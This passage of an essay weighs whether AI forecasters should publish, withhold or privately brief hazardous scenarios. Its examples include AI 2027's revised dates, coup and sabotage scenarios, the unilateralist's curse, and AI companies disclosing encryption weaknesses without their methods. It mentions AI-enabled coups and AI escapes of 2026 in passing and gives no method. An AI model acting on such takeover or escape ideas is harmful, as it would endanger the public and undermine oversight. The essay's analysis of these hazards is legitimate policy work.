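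Intelligence services were sabotaging foreign projects long before AI companies existed, so they learn nothing about sabotage from a forecast that merely lists it as an option. They may learn something about the author's side. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then trying hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development slowly and pursue "various strategies to slow down China", which is the AI Futures Project's Plan B. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that even the Americans keenest on a deal are keeping coercion in reserve. Amodei was blunter in the essay Lifland was answering, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

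Leaving out the fallback plan would remove only part of this hazard, because a Chinese analyst would expect any American strategist to have one. A list of targets or methods would be much more hazardous to publish than a general mention of sabotage. Such a list would mostly help small groups, since a state's planners can make their own.

Ideas for seizing power are the hardest to judge. The dangerous reader may be a general, a security chief or a company executive rather than a whole government. *AI 2027* includes coup scenarios. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and the worry is that someone who controlled enough capable AI might not need them. A large security service has probably thought about this, but an ambitious individual may not have. Bostrom discussed a similar problem with surveillance, in which a decent government builds a database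 on its citizens for good reasons and a worse government elsewhere sees it as "an inspiring precedent".

However, the people who would have to stop a coup also need to know about the danger, and a legislator or junior officer is less likely than a plotter to look for information about it. A general description of the danger and the safeguards against it is enough for them. A detailed plan would mostly help the plotter, and it takes only one incautious author to publish one, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

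### Wrong dates

Bostrom left false information out of his classification because many of its harms are obvious. Those harms can also be enormous. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because of false claims about weapons of mass destruction. According to CTC Sentinel, the invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members.

Honest forecasters also make mistakes, and a detailed forecast has more places to make them. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to think through specific possibilities even if each is unlikely. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the story has about an 11% chance of coming true. It may feel much more likely because it reads like an account of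 something that happened. Bostrom calls this kind of problem an evocation hazard, in which a vivid description affects people in ways that dry prose would not.

The dates in *AI 2027* show most clearly how quickly a forecast can go out of date. Its authors have since forecast two milestones on the way to superintelligence. An automated coder is AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

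| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI: 2027 the single likeliest year, medians somewhat later |
| January 2026 | Automated coder: late 2029 (Kokotajlo), early 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder: mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier again; superhuman AI researcher: 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: likely in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

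The April figures are from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that could automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The forecasts moved later and then earlier as evidence came in. In February, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. METR's report then implied that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. Less than three months before that report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model, Kokotajlo's, had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance.

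The November forecast could be wrong too. The group published it in a hurry, warned that the modelling might contain errors, and relied on METR's report more than on any other evidence. The group also assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down much. Until August, it hadn't made clear whether it had allowed for government intervention in its dates or assumed that companies would move as fast as technically possible. A foreign official could have read the same year either as a prediction of what would happen or as the earliest realistic date.

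News of the revisions spread unevenly. In January, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo and his colleagues now expected superintelligence around 2034. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), published by a small AI news site on 12 October, repeated that date more than six months after Kokotajlo and his colleagues had started bringing their forecasts forward. Less than a month later, they were predicting superhuman AI researchers in 2027. Even their own website's link to the "latest forecasts" still led to January's after July 2026, when the site already linked to *AI 2040*.

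A rival government that took the title *AI 2027* literally had a reason to hurry in 2025. In January 2026 it might have decided that the Americans had raised a false alarm, and in November it might have ignored a forecast with better evidence behind it. A near date can also rush people. For example, three days after the November update, Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, urged people doing non-technical AI safety work to switch to projects that could produce results within 6 to 12 months, with the aim of getting AI companies to pause or slow down sharply. A government that believed the same date could react just as hastily by choosing to race.

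Mistakes about a rival's plans may do more damage than mistakes about dates because they are harder to detect. Everyone can see when a predicted year has passed without superintelligence, but a government that is racing in secret can look much like one that isn't racing. In August, after its mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", had been online for 16 months, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it seemed "more of a miss". An American official who had believed the chapter could have continued to believe it even then, reasoning that China would keep its nationalised project secret.

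### What rivals learn elsewhere

A major power has much better sources than essays. It can use the models that American companies release, track their chip orders and spy on them. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), from the team behind *AI 2027*, supports this objection. It argues that slowing down American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. If that is right, an American company can help China more by releasing one strong model than a forecaster could by writing a book.

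Chinese behaviour fits this too. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, named two actual models when he explained why American AI alarmed him. The *Global Times* judged Anthropic's sincerity by its purchases of computing power. Even for learning how seriously insiders take automated AI research, an open letter from late July 2026 is a better source than the forecasts. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed it, asking the American government to support an international effort to pace that research.

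The objection is right about facts, but leaders often overlook facts they already have. In the spring and summer of 2001, the CIA repeatedly sent senior American officials highly classified warnings that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack. According to Bergen, the officials discounted them because they were preoccupied with states such as Iraq. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark about Pearl Harbor that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Beria likewise did not act on his physicists' recommendation to build a hydrogen bomb until Truman announced an American one. A scenario can make a strange possibility familiar to leaders, which a spreadsheet of chip orders can't do.

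This reply has limits, because the officials' priorities changed only after the attack, even though their own intelligence service had correctly warned them in 2001. A foreign essay would usually have less chance of winning a leader's attention than those warnings did.

After Mythos and the escapes of 2026, an American author also told Chinese leaders very little new by writing that AI was powerful and advancing quickly. The attention hazard is greater for possibilities that have not yet happened, such as an AI-enabled coup or a country gaining a decisive military advantage by automating its research a few months before its rival.

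## How should an author choose between publishing, withholding and briefing in private?

An author who has finished a forecast can publish it, withhold it, or show it only to people who might act on it. Withholding is most tempting when the forecast describes something a foreign leader may never have taken seriously, such as an AI-enabled coup, but other people might read it too.

### The case against silence

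A major power loses little when an author withholds a forecast, because its spies, scientists and companies can work out most of what the forecast contains. Voters, legislators, journalists and smaller countries lose more. In 2026, for example, American AI companies found weaknesses in encryption that people use every day. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of them from its American partner through classified channels, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). A country without such a partner had to rely mostly on press releases.

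Silence also leaves decisions to whoever already has the information. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) says that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, examines unreleased AI models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. He likened this to a secret regulatory regime, though he named no sources for it and thought the government was handling AI sensibly. Even if he is right, legislators can't improve a policy they don't know exists, and a forecaster who briefs only the agency doesn't inform them.

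If a forecast stays private, outsiders also can't check what it got right and wrong. For *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo reviewed his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. He had expected AI propaganda to split Americans into separate ideological internets, and admitted that he had basically got this wrong. He had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. He had also underestimated chatbot use, expecting hundreds of millions of users by 2026 when by his count there were already billions. Some of his predictions were too vague to grade. Collier found parts of *AI 2027* implausible, but became more worried by it because the earlier essay had done so well.

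A private text may not stay private, either. Beijing can dismiss a public essay as posturing, but a confidential memo that Chinese spies steal from a Washington think tank looks much more like what Americans really believe, because its author did not expect Chinese readers. A stolen memo with the same plot as *AI 2027* could do more than the public version to convince Beijing that the United States was determined to win.

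### The case for restraint

An author can wait three months and still publish, but can't take the text back afterwards. Corrections help less than they should because people may keep citing the old version, as happened with Kokotajlo's forecasts.

Authors are also badly placed to weigh the benefits of publishing against the harms. An author whose forecast does well gains readers, invitations and perhaps funding, but if the forecast makes a foreign ministry hurry, the harm falls on everybody and the author will probably never find out. Even a conscientious author will find the benefits easier to imagine.

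The benefit to the public may be small, too. *AI 2027* has had millions of readers, so another scenario about a race to superintelligence will mostly repeat what people have already heard. It might add only one vivid possibility that nobody had written down before, and that is also the part most likely to give a general or a security chief an idea.

Some of the benefits don't require publication. Kokotajlo told Collier that writing a possibility out in detail can show that it is either more or less plausible than he had thought. A private draft does this just as well. If a warning concerns a flaw at one company, the author can tell the company directly. Staying quiet also reveals little, unlike the sudden gap in the physics journals that alerted Flerov.

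Restraint therefore makes most sense for a new and specific danger that only a few people could do anything about. It makes much less sense for a general warning that needs political support.

### The sequel Kokotajlo didn't publish

Kokotajlo once left the most dramatic part of a forecast unpublished. His *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but the sequel did not appear until *AI 2027*, nearly four years later.

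When Kokotajlo announced *AI 2027*, he wrote that he had meant to continue his earlier essay to AGI and beyond but had "chickened out". He didn't say what he had been afraid of. *Introducing AI 2027* adds that OpenAI hired him a year after the essay and that he was less free to speculate publicly while he worked there. Neither explanation mentions foreign governments or describes his decision as a way to protect the world from a dangerous idea.

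When a forecaster says nothing, people outside the AI companies lose more than people inside them. Kokotajlo recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2021 thought the published essay seemed about right. They would probably have found much of the sequel familiar too. Outsiders, most of whom had never talked to an AI, would have learned far more from it but would have been less inclined to believe it.

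### A rule with invented numbers

An author can put both cases into one sum. Suppose a text has a 10% chance of making a rival more cautious, which brings a benefit *B*, and a 4% chance of making it hurry, which does a harm *H*. (All the numbers in this example are pure invention.) As far as the rival is concerned, publication helps if

0.10 × *B* > 0.04 × *H*, or equivalently *H* < 2.5 × *B*.

Caution and haste move the chance of the same disaster in opposite directions, so *B* and *H* could easily be about equal, in which case publication helps. But *H* might be much more than 2.5 times *B* if haste is harder to reverse than caution. A cautious government can change its mind next year, but one that has built a huge secret programme will not easily close it, and by then its rivals may have started their own.

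The rival may already know what the text contains. If the chance of this is *k*, and a rival that already knows does not react, the expected effect becomes

(1 − *k*) × (0.10 × *B* − 0.04 × *H*).

With *B* set at 100, the results are as follows.

| | Rival doesn't know the content (*k* = 0) | Rival very probably knows it (*k* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Haste does 150 units of harm | +4 | +0.4 |
| Haste does 400 units of harm | −6 | −0.6 |

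The rival's knowledge makes the effect ten times smaller but doesn't change its sign. This assumes that the knowledge reduces both chances by the same proportion. A government that has thought hard about the prize but not the danger might learn from the text's warning without becoming more likely to hurry.

When the effect on the rival is this small, the effects at home matter more. Suppose the text has a 20% chance of prompting better safety rules in the author's own country, a benefit of 30, and a 5% chance of helping to push that country into a race, a harm of 150. The expected effect at home is 6 − 7.5 = −1.5, which outweighs the +0.4 from the rival, so the author should not publish this version. If giving the rivalry less space in the text cuts the chance of a race to 2%, the effect at home becomes 6 − 3 = +3, and the author should publish the revised version.

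Nobody can measure these chances, and the famous historical cases make them look higher than they are. The calculation still helps show which guesses matter. An author who worries far more about Beijing than about Washington probably has the priorities backwards, at least for content that Beijing already knows.

### When any one of ten can publish

Other people may be deciding whether to publish the same idea. Suppose ten groups could each publish a harmful text, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 65%, even if none of them is reckless. This is the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them.

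Real groups are not fully independent, because forecasters tend to read the same posts and share the same assumptions. The blogger SE Gyges similarly argues in *se gyges response to ai 2027* that Kokotajlo's departure from OpenAI over safety shows that he disagreed with the company about something serious, but not that his other assumptions differ from OpenAI's. If all ten groups always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would fall to 10%, but they could not catch each other's mistakes.

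One remedy is to publish only if others who know the idea agree. If a group needs the agreement of two of the other nine, a harmful text is published only when at least three of the ten misjudge it, which happens about 7% of the time. Giving every group a veto would be safer still, but if each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a useful text dangerous, at least one will block that text 65% of the time. Requiring only three groups to agree would almost never block it.

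Consultation has drawbacks even when the voting rule is sensible. The author has to show a possibly dangerous text to more people, any of whom could leak it. Reviewers may object because the text embarrasses them, especially if they work for AI companies. The rule also binds only those who accept it. Szilard's first attempt to keep fission research secret failed because one group in Paris refused.

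A single gatekeeper would avoid the problem of ten separate judges. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the privacy and security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has proposed security clearances for AI companies' work on cryptography and a "first look" at what they find. But the NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it may want to keep a weakness secret and exploit it. Soghoian thinks the government's existing process for weighing secrecy against safety is biased.

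The easiest remedy is for an author to treat other people's silence as evidence. If several competent groups have clearly had the same idea and none has published it, the next group should find out why. The others may have thought it dangerous, or they may just not have had time to write it up.

### Redaction, briefings, exercises and co-authors

Publishing in full and staying silent are not the only choices, so an author should compare publication with the best alternative.

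Redaction can remove a security flaw or a list of targets, but it does little when the idea itself is the hazard. Visible cuts also attract attention, and readers can't tell what the author removed. Kokotajlo has said the team dropped many subplots and some of the juicier material from *AI 2027* because of closer scrutiny, limited space and the number of authors. A suspicious official in Beijing could still imagine that the cuts included a sabotage plan.

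Private briefings reach people who can act, and they let an author be frank about a named company or country. But an American author will usually brief American officials, who could start a race themselves, and there may be no one present to criticise the forecast. Someone who fears a race should therefore be at least as careful about briefings as about blog posts. Briefings can also come with conditions. Soghoian understands that the people who know what the AI companies found have had to promise secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke out. A forecaster who accepted such terms could no longer correct a false rumour.

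In a tabletop exercise, officials spend a few hours playing governments and companies in an imagined crisis. They find out how they would react instead of being told a prediction, and the author learns which parts of the scenario make officials want to race, so an exercise is a good way to test a draft. But the organisers decide how the technology behaves. If they assume that a three-month lead is decisive, the players will probably leave believing it, and few people outside the room will have a chance to object.

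Joint work with foreign scholars puts the same text in front of both governments. A Chinese co-author might have warned the AI Futures Project that its chapter on China's awakening was unlikely to come true. Chinese readers would also find it harder to dismiss a joint text as an American ploy. The drawback is that each side can sign only what it can defend at home, so a joint text would probably leave out the model theft and the race, much as the popular Chinese summaries did. An author should also assume that Beijing will see the drafts, so this approach is unsuitable for anything that has to stay secret.

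### Announcing a finding and withholding the method

AI companies faced a harder version of this choice over encryption. By VandeHei's account, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The private talks began in the summer of 2026, and the participants kept the secret for months. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

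On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed, in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (2026), that each had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said that the new post-quantum standards did not share these weaknesses, and that they would finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and their "exact discovery timelines". Even the timelines could help a rival estimate how long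 such a search takes and how capable a model it needs.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, which is probably why Anthropic was more open.

Withholding the method of attack makes sense in cryptography because only attackers need it. A bank can replace an algorithm without knowing exactly how it fails. Announcing that the algorithm is vulnerable does tell attackers there is something to find, but thousands of organisations won't replace their encryption without being given a reason.

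The advice revealed part of the secret. Matishak and Martin reported in *Feds* (2026) that the NSA, in its guidance, told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, noticed which algorithms the guidance singled out. According to Soghoian, he inferred that the discovery might be an attack on a common family of elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. If an outsider could infer this within days, foreign intelligence services could too.

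Partial disclosure also confused the public. Two days before the government's warning, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography, and many people mixed up the two. Bitcoin plunged and shares in cybersecurity companies soared. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that an American official felt it necessary to say that people did not need to hoard food. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Soghoian worried that panic would lead to rushed upgrades that could take important systems down. He also asked whether the NSA had known about the weaknesses all along, which nobody without access to classified information can confirm or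 rule out.

Britain's response was calmer. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems, but Whitehouse stressed that it was not optional. His confirmation that the discovery was valid made the American warning more credible, although the NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans.

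Accounts conflict on how Washington treated the research itself. VandeHei reported that the administration had asked the companies to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them had. According to the Reuters report that Soghoian cites, the NSA had already shut the work down. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that on 8 December the agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause.

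Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that discoveries that threaten systems in use should be disclosed cautiously, because defenders need time. But she argues that pausing the research would be a mistake, since nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. A pause at American companies would not stop an adversary from finding the same weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument is sound regardless of who makes it. It doesn't address the fear that China could steal the results, which calls for better security at the companies.

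Forecasters can apply Goldwasser's distinction by continuing to study a dangerous possibility while being careful about what they publish. They may need to study it to know whether publishing is safe.

Scenario authors would find it harder to copy the practice of announcing a finding while withholding the method, because in a scenario the two are often the same. An author who announced that they had found a new way for a security chief to seize power with AI, but refused to describe it, would encourage plotters to look for it without helping a legislator to prevent it. The practice suits measurements better, because an AI company can disclose how much AI is speeding up its research without explaining how it achieved the speedup.
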